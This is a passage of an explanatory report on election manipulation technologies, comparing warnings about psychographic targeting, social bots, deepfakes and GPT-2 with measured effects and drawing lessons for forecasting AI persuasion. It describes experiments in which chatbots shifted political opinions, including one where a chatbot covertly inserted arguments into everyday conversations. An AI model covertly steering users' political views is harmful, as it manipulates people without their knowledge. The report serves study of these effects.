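# Feared and measured effects of manipulation technologies, and what they imply for forecasts of AI persuasion

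## How a feared effect can be compared with a measured one

Since the mid-2010s, politicians, journalists and researchers have warned that new ways of making and delivering political messages could decide elections. Most warnings were about psychographic targeting, which tailors messages to people's personalities; social bots, which pose as people on social media; and deepfakes, which show events that never happened. Social scientists and computer scientists then measured how these tools affect opinions and votes. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have since prompted similar warnings, followed by measurements. The earlier record could inform forecasts about AI persuasion, but only where the warnings and measurements refer to the same effect, and they often refer to different ones.

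### The three technologies

Psychographic targeting means choosing or wording a message to fit a person's inferred personality. Analysts use traces such as the pages someone has liked on Facebook to estimate traits they cannot observe directly, then match a message to the estimate. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) used "openness to experience", a trait that separates people who seek novelty from people who prefer the familiar. Psychographic targeting is a form of microtargeting, which means sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them. It became notorious through the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. People fear that it could sway votes for two reasons. A message built around someone's own fears or values should move that person more than a general one would, and opponents cannot easily reply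 to a message that only its targets see. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), noted in *Democracy disrupted* (2018) that targeted adverts often reach voters without competing messages.

A social bot is a social media account that passes as a person but is run wholly or partly by software. According to *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018), social scientists have applied the term to many kinds of automation, and their definitions often, but not always, include imitating humans, so two counts of "bots" may not cover the same accounts. A false account run by a paid human, as at Russia's Internet Research Agency, is a troll account. Bots don't need to argue well to have the feared effect. In *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014), Ferrara, Varol and colleagues worried that bots create a false impression that a claim or candidate is popular, and that people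 give weight to what many others seem to endorse. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) adds that this false popularity also influences the ranking algorithms that decide which posts people see.

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with machine learning to show something that did not happen. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) feared recordings of real people saying and doing things they never said or did. Such a recording could affect votes directly if voters see a candidate appear to take a bribe, believe it, and vote accordingly before anyone can correct the record. Deepfakes could also affect votes indirectly through the liar's dividend, which is the gain to a person who can dismiss true evidence as fake because everyone knows that fakes exist.

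### What a warning claims

Warnings about manipulation technologies often combine the claims that a tool works technically, that people will use it widely, and that it will change beliefs or votes. Each claim needs its own evidence. A convincing fake video shows that the technique works, and a count of bot accounts shows that people use it. To show an effect on votes, researchers have to compare people who were exposed to the message with similar people who were not.

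Chesney and Citron's summary of their article moves within a few sentences from the realism of deepfakes, to their rapid spread among skilled and unskilled users, to the harms that will follow. The ICO was more careful, stating that it had not tried to establish whether targeted political advertising works, but it still took the parties' heavy spending on such advertising as a sign of its potential. Spending is evidence that campaigners use the advertising and believe in it, but it is weak evidence of effect, because advertisers can be wrong for years. In their survey of the evidence, *Persuasion* (2009), DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe tests by the brewer Anheuser-Busch in the early 1960s in which sales rose both where the firm advertised more and where it advertised less. The firm cut its advertising in most markets.

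Even a careful study can treat how persuasive an advertisement seems as a measure of how much it persuades. Simchon and colleagues asked participants to rate the persuasiveness of political advertisements from 1 to 5, and participants gave slightly higher ratings to advertisements that matched their own openness. From a simulation that counted people as persuaded if their ratings passed the midpoint of the scale, the researchers concluded that matching would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. They noted that fractions of a percentage point decide elections. But they did not measure anyone's opinions before and after seeing the advertisements, and researchers dispute whether ratings can substitute for such measurements. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between self-reported persuasion and attitudes or intentions. *A Framework to Assess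 the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites other research as showing that perceived and actual persuasiveness rarely correspond. Even a correlation of 0.41 leaves most of the variation in attitudes unexplained, so the ratings are a weak basis for estimating how many voters would be persuaded.

### From message to election result

Chen and colleagues follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it. A fuller account of how persuasion affects an election result has five steps.

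The first quantity to compare is the number of people reached. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argue that information has no effect until somebody sees it, and that the bottleneck is the cost of reaching people, not the cost of making content. If they are right, a tool that makes fakes cheaper to produce does not reduce the main expense.

Only some of the people reached pay attention. Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms, offering users $1 to have a conversation with a chatbot. The advertisement reached 8,253 users and produced 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, fewer than one per 100 users.

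Most experiments measure the change per attentive person, which can be large. In a survey experiment, recruited participants are randomly assigned a message or conversation and then answer questions. In one such experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. A choice between candidates may be harder to influence than an opinion on a single policy. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, stress that party loyalties, which often form early in life, filter what voters take from a campaign.

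How long the change lasts matters because elections fall on fixed dates. Five weeks after the conversations, the 13-point gain had shrunk to about 5 points. The effect has to last only a day if the message arrives on the eve of a vote, but months if it arrives in the spring before an autumn election.

Opposing messages then cancel part of the remaining effect. If two rival campaigns each gain 2 points from the same tool, the result does not change. The ICO's worry about adverts that nobody answers is reasonable here, because opposing messages would cancel less of an advert's effect if opponents never saw it.

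The links in the chain are multiplied together, so a very persuasive message that almost nobody sees has almost no effect on the result. Chen and colleagues used such a chain to estimate that 42 million viewers of a video advertisement translated into 21,000 votes.

The effect of a message on people's opinions may not predict its effect on their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no correlation between the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. The importance of a given number of votes also depends on the margin. The psychologist Sander van der Linden makes this point in Scientific American's *Psychological Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, using an experiment on 61 million Facebook users in which messages that encouraged voting had an effect of about 0.39%. He equates this with 282,000 extra votes, compared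 with the margin of about 77,000 by which Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 US presidential election. The comparison is a fair warning against dismissing small effects, but it does not show that the messages could have changed who won, because extra turnout helps a candidate only to the extent that the extra voters favour that candidate.

### Units of effect

If support for a proposal goes from 40 to 42 in every 100 people, it has risen by 2 percentage points. If people rate a candidate from 0 to 100 and the average goes from 50 to 52, the shift is 2 points on the scale. These shifts are not equivalent, because the average rating can rise by 2 points without any voter changing sides.

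To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often express effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely opinions spread around their average. If ratings of the candidate have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 5-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations. In a more uniform group, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same shift would be 0.5 standard deviations.

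The same result can be reported in all these forms. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a field experiment in which a chatbot slipped arguments about universal basic income into the everyday conversations of some participants, chosen at random, for eight weeks. Opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers treated one of their questions as a hypothetical ballot, counting neutral answers as votes against, the shift was 1 percentage point.

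These figures are intention-to-treat effects, which are averages over everyone the researchers assigned to the treatment, including people it never reached. In the chatbot experiment, 40% of the treated group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a 1998 canvassing experiment in New Haven in which turnout was 44.8% among voters not assigned a visit and 47.2% among those assigned one, an intention-to-treat effect of 2.4 points. But canvassers made contact with only 27% of the assigned households. If the visits did nothing for the rest, the effect on those contacted was 2.4 divided by 0.27, or about 9 points. A campaign that wants to know what it will get for its money needs the 2.4-point figure, while the 9-point figure measures how persuasive a doorstep conversation is.

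DellaVigna and Gentzkow prefer a further measure, the persuasion rate, which also allows for people who needed no persuading:

*f* = 100 × (*y*<sub>T</sub> − *y*<sub>C</sub>) / (*e*<sub>T</sub> − *e*<sub>C</sub>) × 1 / (1 − *y*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *y* is the share of people who act as the persuader wishes, *e* is the share who receive the message, and T and C denote the treatment and control groups. *y*<sub>0</sub> is the share who would have acted that way without a message. In their example, a mailing raises turnout by 1 percentage point, only 10% of the treatment group receives it, and 80% of people would vote anyway. The persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. The same mailing can therefore be correctly described as having an effect of "1 point" or "50 percent". Jun and Lee caution in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that the usual form of this measure often overstates the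 true rate.

Relative gains can mislead because they leave out the starting level. Suppose a million people see an ordinary advertisement and 1,000 of them buy the product. When a similar million see a personalised version, 1,500 buy it. Sales are 50% higher, but the share of viewers who bought rose by only 0.05 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.15%. Van der Linden reports gains of 40% in clicks and 50% in purchases from psychologically tailored advertising. Without the base rates, we can't tell from those percentages how many people the tailoring influenced, and he notes that shopping is different from voting.

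### Finding no effect and showing that an effect is small

Every estimate from a sample has some error from chance. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect. When the interval includes zero, researchers report no statistically significant effect, and readers often take this to mean there is no effect.

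Two hypothetical experiments test a message meant to win votes, each with half its participants in a control group and support near 50%. One has 200 participants and finds a gain of 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to 15. The other has 200,000 and finds a gain of 0.1 points, with an interval from about −0.3 to 0.5. Neither result is statistically significant. The small experiment can't rule out a large effect in either direction, whereas the large one makes a gain of more than about half a point unlikely.

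Even a very large experiment can give an imprecise estimate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an advertising experiment on more than 1.5 million Yahoo users in which the group assigned to see a retailer's advertisements bought 3 percent more than the control group. The researchers could not distinguish this difference from chance, because purchases vary widely from person to person and only 64 percent of the assigned group saw the advertisements. An analysis of the people who did see them found a statistically significant gain.

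Political results need the same care. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, found three studies that had compared targeted with untargeted messages from language models, none with a significant difference. That doesn't establish how large a benefit the studies could have missed, but Velez and colleagues report enough detail to estimate this. On their hypothetical ballot, the 1-point shift has an interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. This is consistent with no effect and with a 3-point gain, which would decide many close elections, but not with a 10-point gain. Their three-question index, which is less noisy than a single item, gives a narrower interval, from roughly zero to 0.069 standard deviations. The case that the effect was small rests on the upper end of that interval, not on the lower end being close to zero.

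Whether an upper limit is small depends on what it is used for. Half a point is negligible to a party 10 points behind but could decide an election close enough for a recount. The interval also covers only chance error in the quantity the researchers measured. It does not account for effects that appear later or in people who did not take part.

### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses as the starting estimate for a new case. Any new case belongs to many such sets, and their outcomes differ. When there is little direct evidence about the new case, the forecast stays close to the starting estimate, so it depends largely on which class the forecaster chose.

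Persuasion by language models could be placed in several reference classes. Simon and Altay place the fear of AI in elections within a recurring cycle of panics over new technologies, and a forecaster who adopts that class starts from a low estimate. Summerfield and colleagues point to conversation between people, and to doorstep canvassing that durably changed attitudes to transgender rights and immigration. A forecaster who starts there would expect considerably larger effects from a machine that can hold millions of conversations at once. In some classes researchers measured turnout or votes, and in others they measured answers to a questionnaire minutes after a conversation, so switching classes may change the unit of the forecast as well as the estimate.

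## The warnings as they were made

Psychographic targeting, bots and deepfakes are useful as a reference class only if we know what people predicted about them. If someone warned only that harm was possible, a small measured effect does not prove them wrong. The original sources include a salesman's talks, a whistleblower's testimony, a computer science paper and a law review article. Few contain a prediction that anyone could have checked against an election result.

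### What Cambridge Analytica sold

Cambridge Analytica was the American brand of SCL Group, a British contractor for armed forces and political campaigns. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed to know the personality of every American voter. *We've modeled every personality of every voter in the United States* (Miller, 2015) quoted an interview from a year before the 2016 election in which Nix complimented the reporter's leopard-print shoes and joked about adding them to a "personality file".

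Nix gave a fuller pitch in September 2016 at the Concordia Summit, a conference in New York. He said that hundreds of thousands of Americans had filled in a survey, and that the firm had used their answers to predict the personality of every adult in the country. Fox 5 NY's *Can big data analysis swing a political election* also reports his claim that the firm held 4,000 to 5,000 data points on each adult. He argued that personality drives behaviour and behaviour influences votes. To promote gun rights, the firm would show anxious, conscientious voters a burglar's hand smashing a window, and show voters who cared about tradition and family a man and a child shooting ducks at sunset.

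The firm could have tested both halves of this pitch by comparing its predictions with the questionnaire answers of people outside the original survey, and by randomly assigning some voters the matching advert and others a standard one. Instead it pointed to its clients' results. The day after Donald Trump won, Nix said in a company press release that the firm's "revolutionary approach" had played "such an integral part" in the victory.

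That press release opens the article that made the firm famous, which the journalists Hannes Grassegger and Mikael Krogerus published in the Swiss weekly Das Magazin in December 2016. The English version, *Cambridge Analytica exposed* (2016), follows the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who had shown that an average of 68 Facebook "likes" could predict with 85% accuracy whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican. The article suggests that the firm had used a similar method to help elect Trump. Its evidence was Nix's account, early results from commercial advertising on Facebook, and what the journalists called clues: Ted Cruz's surprising rise in the Republican primaries, higher rural turnout, fewer early votes by African Americans, and Trump's low spending.

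All of these clues have other possible explanations. For example, we would also expect low spending from a candidate who got a lot of free news coverage. The journalists reported that the firm would not provide any proof of effectiveness, and they conceded that the question might be impossible to answer. But they also called Facebook the "ultimate weapon", and readers were more likely to remember that. After the German version appeared, the firm stated that "Psychographics was hardly used at all." This does not strictly contradict the press release, which had credited "data-driven communication", but it is hard to reconcile with Nix's talk at Concordia.

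### Christopher Wylie's disclosures

In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former research director at Cambridge Analytica, told reporters how the firm had obtained data from more than 50 million Facebook profiles. The Observer wrote that the firm had used the profiles to build software to "predict and influence choices at the ballot box", and quoted Wylie as saying that it had targeted people's "inner demons".

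Ten days later he described the intended mechanism to the British parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee. According to the transcript, *Oral evidence* (2018), the firm looked for people who were both open to unusual ideas and anxious, and so more prone to conspiracy theories. It could then surround them with stories on blogs and websites until they began to wonder why the mainstream media were not covering them. These early adopters would pass the idea on to others.

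Wylie gave the committee contracts, invoices and emails, which are good evidence that the firm acquired the data. His evidence of an effect on votes was much weaker. When a member asked whether anyone had assessed the effect on the 2016 Brexit referendum, Wylie replied that an athlete caught doping loses the medal whether or not the drug mattered. He then said it was "completely reasonable" to think the result could have been different without cheating. He was referring to illegal overspending by the Leave campaign through AggregateIQ, a Canadian company linked to SCL, rather than to psychological profiling.

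He also cited AggregateIQ's conversion rates of 5% to 7%, compared with a usual 1% or 2%. A conversion is an action such as filling in a form, donating or attending an event. The rate doesn't measure how many people changed their vote, since those who donate to a campaign mostly support it already. Wylie had seen these rates on American projects and said he had not seen the Brexit work closely.

In his *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Wylie (2018) responded to doubts that profiling works by citing peer-reviewed research and a Facebook patent application for inferring users' personalities. Both are evidence that software can estimate personality from online activity, but not that messages based on those estimates change votes. He also said he had left the firm in late 2014 and had never worked directly on its American campaigns, so he could not have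 observed their effects in 2016.

### Eitan Hersh's testimony

The most thorough dissent came from Eitan Hersh, a political scientist at Tufts University who had written a book about campaign databases. In *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* (2018), he told the same Senate committee that he doubted Cambridge Analytica had affected the election. He began with earlier exaggerations by the New York Times in 2004, the Washington Post in 2008 and CNN in 2012. All three had reported that campaigns could work out what individual voters were thinking, when campaigns' most useful information came from public records such as party registration.

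Hersh distinguished mobilisation, getting likely supporters to vote, from persuasion, changing someone's choice. Campaigns can learn how to mobilise more easily because public records show who voted. The secret ballot hides whom people voted for, so campaigns rarely find out which persuasive messages worked. People who were open to persuasion yesterday may not be today, and the effect of a message fades quickly. Nix had defined persuadable voters as likely voters whose preference the campaign did not know. Hersh called this a common convention that has almost no relation to who can be persuaded.

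Hersh also doubted that the profiles were accurate. In the campaign models he had studied, predictions of which voters were black or Hispanic were wrong 25% to 30% of the time, even though names and addresses are informative about race. He expected predictions of personality to be much worse. In experiments he ran with Brian Schaffner, voters penalised candidates for messages aimed at groups the voters did not belong to, and these losses often cancelled the gains. Suppose a tailored message gains 2 points among people it fits and loses 2 points among people it doesn't. If the model is right about 70% of its targets, the net gain is 0.8 points, and if it is right about half of them, the gain is zero.

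This argument may apply less well to personality than to religion or race. Outsiders can easily tell that a message addressed to a religious group is meant for someone else, but not that an advert showing a burglar is meant for anxious people. Hersh also had no direct measurement of the firm's adverts. He said his scepticism came "with a high degree of uncertainty" and asked that independent researchers get access to Facebook's data. He accepted that such data could help campaigns to mobilise supporters, especially in states that do not record party affiliation, and he warned that other firms would try harder.

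Hersh's strongest point was that Trump's victory and Cruz's growing name recognition were not evidence that the targeting worked, because many other things were happening in those campaigns. Cambridge Analytica or Facebook could have run an experiment to show an effect, but as far as Hersh knew, neither had published one.

Kroll (2018) reported that staff on Ben Carson's presidential campaign, an early client, also had doubts, thinking the firm at best in over its head and at worst a sham. The ICO later found that people inside SCL doubted the reliability of the company's work. But Briant, who submitted evidence about the firm to the Senate committee, disputed both Hersh's doubts and another witness's argument that the firm's methods were "nothing new".

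### Counting bots

The best-known warning about bots in the 2016 election came from *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (Bessi and Ferrara, 2016), which estimated that bots had produced 19% of the election conversation on Twitter. Bessi and Ferrara, two computer scientists at the University of Southern California, collected 20.7 million tweets about the election, posted by about 2.8 million accounts between 16 September and 21 October. They ran detection software on the 50,000 most active accounts, and it classified 7,183 as likely bots. From these results they estimated that about 400,000 of all the accounts, or 15%, were bots and had posted about 3.8 million of the tweets. Researchers have since disputed how well such software identifies bots.

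Bessi and Ferrara also found that human users rarely replied to bots but retweeted them at about the same rate as they retweeted other people. They inferred that bots were very effective at spreading information, and added that a stream of positive tweets from pro-Trump bots could give a false impression of grassroots support. They did not measure whether anyone's view of a candidate had changed, and wrote cautiously that bots could "potentially alter public opinion". They also said it was impossible to determine who was operating the accounts.

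The caution faded as the finding spread. The researchers' engineering school, USC Viterbi, announced that the bots had "the express purpose of distorting the online discussion", although nobody knew who ran them or why. The university that hosts the journal reported the study in UIC Today under the headline *UIC journal shows 'bots' sway political discourse, could impact election*, and in that article Ferrara said that bots were influencing political discourse "as never before". The headline of a later article by Ferrara, *How Twitter bots affected the US presidential campaign*, presents the effect as established, though an editor may have written it. Without new data, these reports described a large share of the tweets as a large influence on the debate, which many readers would take to mean an influence on votes.

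### Deepfakes before and during 2024

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron circulated a draft of their article on deepfakes in 2018 and published it in 2019. They argued that a fake could sway an election if its maker released it early enough to spread but too late for the victim to refute it. They supported this with demonstrations of the technology, research on how fast false news travels, and hypothetical scenarios. They had no case of a deepfake changing a vote, and could hardly have had one, since the technology had been widely available for only about a year. They argued for preparing the law in advance but did not estimate how often such a fake would succeed.

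By the start of 2024, a year with national elections in many large countries, the warnings had become broader. In its Global Risks Report that January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts. The ranking covered false information of every kind, not only deepfakes. The survey defined the risk as false information that significantly shifts public opinion, so respondents were rating how bad such a shift would be. The ranking is therefore not independent evidence that false information would cause one.

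The public was also worried. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC in late 2023, 58% of US adults expected AI tools to increase the spread of false and misleading information during the coming election. In an Elon University survey in spring 2024, about 70% thought AI-generated fake material was likely to affect the election. Polls like these measure how far the warnings had spread, since most respondents had no evidence about the effects of deepfakes beyond what they got from news coverage.

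### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI issued an early warning about language models in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misuses the company's staff could imagine, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, and automated abuse or fake content on social media. Because of these concerns, OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and published a much smaller one. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

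OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits. In August 2019, OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters and said that malicious use of it could change the plan to release the full model (OpenAI, 2019). Meanwhile, several outside researchers replicated the work in whole or in part, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

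When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing but no instances, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. Its partners at Cornell University had found that people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

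This was a weak test of the original warning, because for those nine months the public had only the smaller versions and some replications, and OpenAI could report only the misuse it knew about. The credibility scores, like ratings of persuasiveness, did not measure whether anyone had changed their mind.

Critics thought from the start that the warning was overdone. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that many language researchers saw no reason to withhold the model except to generate media hype. The digital rights group EFF objected to hints of danger without supporting evidence. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave a different reason for the staged release in MIT Technology Review, saying that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. On that reasoning, the staged release could be worthwhile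 even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

### Who gained from exaggeration

Cambridge Analytica had the most obvious motive to promote its influence. Nix put its earnings from the American campaign at over $15 million, and after Trump's victory the firm toured European conferences to advertise its success. It played down psychographics when journalists asked awkward questions, but when an undercover reporter posed as a potential client, executives took credit for all the research, data, analytics and targeting, as WHYY's *In hidden-camera exposé, Cambridge Analytica executives boast of role in Trump win* reports.

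Hersh saw similar incentives among consultants, who embellish their work to attract clients, and journalists, who need a story about why the winner won and find the latest technology a convenient explanation. Facebook's incentives conflicted, because evidence that targeting failed would hurt its advertising business, while evidence that it worked would raise fears of manipulation.

Warnings from researchers also bring attention to their work, though this doesn't show that they were insincere. An incentive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for better evidence, especially for Nix's claims, since he was selling the product and published no test of them.

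### Forecasts and possibilities

| Claim | Date | Evidence offered | Could it be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nix: the firm can predict every US adult's personality | 2015–2016 | A large survey and purchased data | Yes, against questionnaires from people outside the survey |
| Nix: the firm was integral to Trump's win | November 2016 | The win itself | Only with experiments during the campaign |
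| *Cambridge Analytica exposed*: personality targeting may have helped Trump win | December 2016 | Nix's account, commercial adverts, election "clues" | Hardly, after the vote |
| Wylie: without cheating, the Brexit result could have been different | March 2018 | Spending and conversion rates | Hardly, after the vote |
| Bessi and Ferrara: bots could alter public opinion | November 2016 | Estimated number of bots, tweets and retweets | Yes, by measuring exposure and opinions |
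| Chesney and Citron: a well-timed deepfake could sway an election | 2018–2019 | Demonstrations and scenarios | A case could confirm it, but no single election could refute it |
| OpenAI: people could misuse GPT-2 to deceive at scale | February 2019 | Samples of the model's text | Misuse could confirm it, but its absence could not refute it |
| World Economic Forum: false information is the most severe two-year risk | January 2024 | Survey of experts | Only in part, because the ranking gives no size of effect |
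| US public: AI will spread more falsehoods in the election | Late 2023 | Opinion poll | Yes, by measuring how much false material circulated |

Nix asserted most clearly that a technology had changed votes, but he did so in a press release after the election. Wylie's claim about Brexit also concerned a past result, and it was about overspending. The poll respondents did make a forecast, but it was about the spread of false material, which could increase without changing any votes. The World Economic Forum set a time limit but did not say what would count as the risk materialising.

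Bessi and Ferrara, Chesney and Citron, and OpenAI mostly warned that something could happen. One election without visible harm doesn't prove these warnings wrong, and they may have been good reasons to take precautions. But they are of little use to a forecaster, who needs to know how likely and how large the harm would be. "A deepfake could swing an election" is true whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand. A testable forecast would need a size and a date, such as a shift of at least one percentage point in a named election. Even Sam Altman's 2023 prediction that AI would become superhuman at persuasion before it became superhuman in general didn't include a size or a date.

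## Experiments on psychologically targeted messages

Academic researchers have since tested the two claims behind Alexander Nix's sales pitch. The first is that online activity reveals personality, and the evidence supports it fairly well. The second is that a message fitted to someone's personality persuades them better than the message they would otherwise have received. Results for this claim vary, partly because the alternatives used for comparison differ greatly between studies.

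### From likes to an advert

To infer personality from online activity, researchers need people who have shared that activity and also answered a personality questionnaire. Many studies used data from myPersonality, a Facebook app that ran from 2007 to 2012. Users took real psychological tests, got their results immediately, and could let the app record their profiles, including the pages they had liked. Researchers could then see which likes tend to go with which traits. Simchon and colleagues cite a study in which software given 300 of a person's likes judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did.

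Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by its interests but not by its personality. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) got around this in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* by using the pages people liked as a proxy for personality. For each page, they averaged the extraversion scores of the myPersonality users who had liked it. They kept pages that had at least 400 such users and close to neutral averages on the other four traits in the standard five-trait model, then picked those with the highest and lowest average extraversion. For example, they treated people who liked "Making People Laugh" as extraverts and people who liked "Stargate" as introverts. They entered the chosen pages as interests on Facebook's advertising platform, which showed the adverts to people associated with at least one of them.

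This is a crude way to sort people. The "introverted" pages had an average extraversion score only 0.2 standard deviations below the mean. If extraversion varies as much within that audience as among users in general, about 58% of the audience were less extraverted than average. The "extraverted" pages scored 0.54 standard deviations above the mean, so on the same assumption about 71% of their audience were more extraverted than average. Matz and colleagues argue that their results therefore understate what an advertiser could achieve with people's full histories. That is plausible, but likes also reflect age, education and taste, so an advert may work better on people who like "Stargate" for reasons other than introversion.

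### Gains in clicks and purchases

Matz and colleagues ran three advertising campaigns that reached over 3.5 million people. The largest was for a British beauty retailer and targeted women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five adverts to appeal to extraverts and five to appeal to introverts, and a panel of 38 women confirmed that the two sets differed as intended. Over seven days, Facebook showed each set to both the extraverted and the introverted audience. This design separates the effect of matching adverts to personality from the possibility that one set of adverts was better or one audience was keener on cosmetics.

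The campaign reached 3,129,993 people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people reached. Adverts that matched the audience produced 238 purchases from 1,576,505 people, and mismatched adverts produced 152 from 1,553,488. Matched adverts produced 54% more purchases per person reached, which is the source of the widely quoted gain of "up to 50%". Matching raised the purchase rate from 0.0098% to 0.0151%, which is about five more purchases per 100,000 people, or 84 among the 1.58 million who saw a matched advert.

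The other two campaigns promoted mobile games. For a crossword app, the researchers matched adverts to openness to experience, again showing both versions to both audiences. For a puzzle game, they used an audience the company already targeted and found from its likes that it was introverted on average. They then replaced the company's high-energy text with "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The following rates per 100,000 people reached are calculated from the paper's counts. The alternative is the mismatched advert for the first two products and the company's standard advert for the puzzle game.

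| Product and outcome | Matched advert | Alternative | Relative gain | Extra per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, clicks | 330 | 330 | 0% | 0 |
| Beauty retailer, purchases | 15.1 | 9.8 | 54% | 5.3 |
| Crossword app, clicks | 1,520 | 1,110 | 37% | 410 |
| Crossword app, installations | 661 | 507 | 30% | 154 |
| Puzzle game, clicks | 730 | 560 | 30% | 170 |
| Puzzle game, installations | 374 | 324 | 15% | 50 |

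The gains of 40% in clicks and 50% in purchases come from different campaigns. In the beauty campaign, matching made no difference to clicks. In the crossword campaign, almost all of the gain in installations came from people low in openness. Among them, 0.96% installed the app after a matched advert, compared with 0.41% after a mismatched one. People high in openness were slightly less likely to install it after a matched advert, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

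Relative gains are the right measure for a retailer. Matching cut the beauty company's advertising cost per purchase from about £12.70 to £8.10. Assessing the threat to elections requires the absolute figures. If a campaign could win votes at the same rate as the beauty adverts won extra purchases, showing matched adverts to 10 million people would gain it about 530 votes. The real rate could be higher, because a vote costs no money, or lower, because people often have firmer views about parties than about cosmetics.

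### Who saw each advert

In a 2018 letter to the journal that published the study, the marketing and economics researchers Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had not assigned viewers to adverts at random. An advertiser defines an audience of perhaps millions of people, and Facebook's software tries to show each advert to the people in that audience most likely to respond to it. The introverts who saw the beauty adverts designed for introverts may therefore have had different shopping habits from the introverts who saw the ones designed for extraverts. If so, some or all of the gain could come from Facebook's choice of viewers.

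The crossed design doesn't solve this problem, because Facebook could have found better prospects for each matched advert than for each mismatched one. In the beauty campaign, matched and mismatched adverts drew clicks at the same rate, but 4.6% of the people who clicked on a matched advert bought something, compared with 3.0% of those who clicked on a mismatched one. Matched adverts may have attracted more serious shoppers, or Facebook may have shown those adverts to people who were more likely to buy anyway.

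Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results. In the original paper, the effects in the beauty and crossword campaigns held up after they controlled for age, so age differences between the viewers are less of a concern. But they could not control for differences that only Facebook could observe, such as past purchases.

They proposed to replicate the work with the platform's own tool for comparing adverts, but this may not be enough. Braun (2024), in *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research*, explains that platforms target different users with different adverts during these tests. An advertiser can learn from the test which advert performed better on the platform, but can't separate the effect of the advert's content from the effect of who saw it.

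Researchers can avoid the problem by taking control of what people see. For *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install a browser extension that could hide adverts or replace targeted ones with untargeted ones. Removing the targeting sharply reduced clicks. This is good evidence that commercial targeting works, but Facebook targets adverts using everything it knows about its users, and the experiment did not test whether matching adverts to personality adds anything.

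The objection by Eckles and his co-authors reduces the 2017 study to suggestive evidence that matching can increase sales, but does not show that the effect is zero. Even if we take the results at face value, the absolute gains are small.

### Choosing among political adverts

Tailoring a political message helps only if people respond differently to different messages. If the best advert for young people is also the best for pensioners, a campaign can show it to everyone and lose nothing. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites several studies in which political messages moved different groups by similar amounts. But a small average effect may hide a larger one in a particular group, which is why *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues that research on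 digital campaigns has focused too much on averages.

In 2022 Ben Tappin and colleagues tested how much a campaign could gain by exploiting such differences. They showed more than 23,000 Americans video adverts for either an immigration bill called the US Citizenship Act or a universal basic income, and trained a model to predict which advert would work best on each kind of person. They then assigned over 5,000 new participants to see the advert predicted to work best on them, the advert that had done best overall, a random advert, or only basic information about the policy.

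According to MIT News' *Study*, the targeted adverts could be 70% more effective than the single best advert. If the best advert raised support for a policy by 3 percentage points, for example, targeted adverts would raise it by about 5. Most of the advantage came from the immigration bill, and targeting did not clearly beat the alternatives on universal basic income. The advantage was also smaller in another experiment, which tested a less common kind of campaign.

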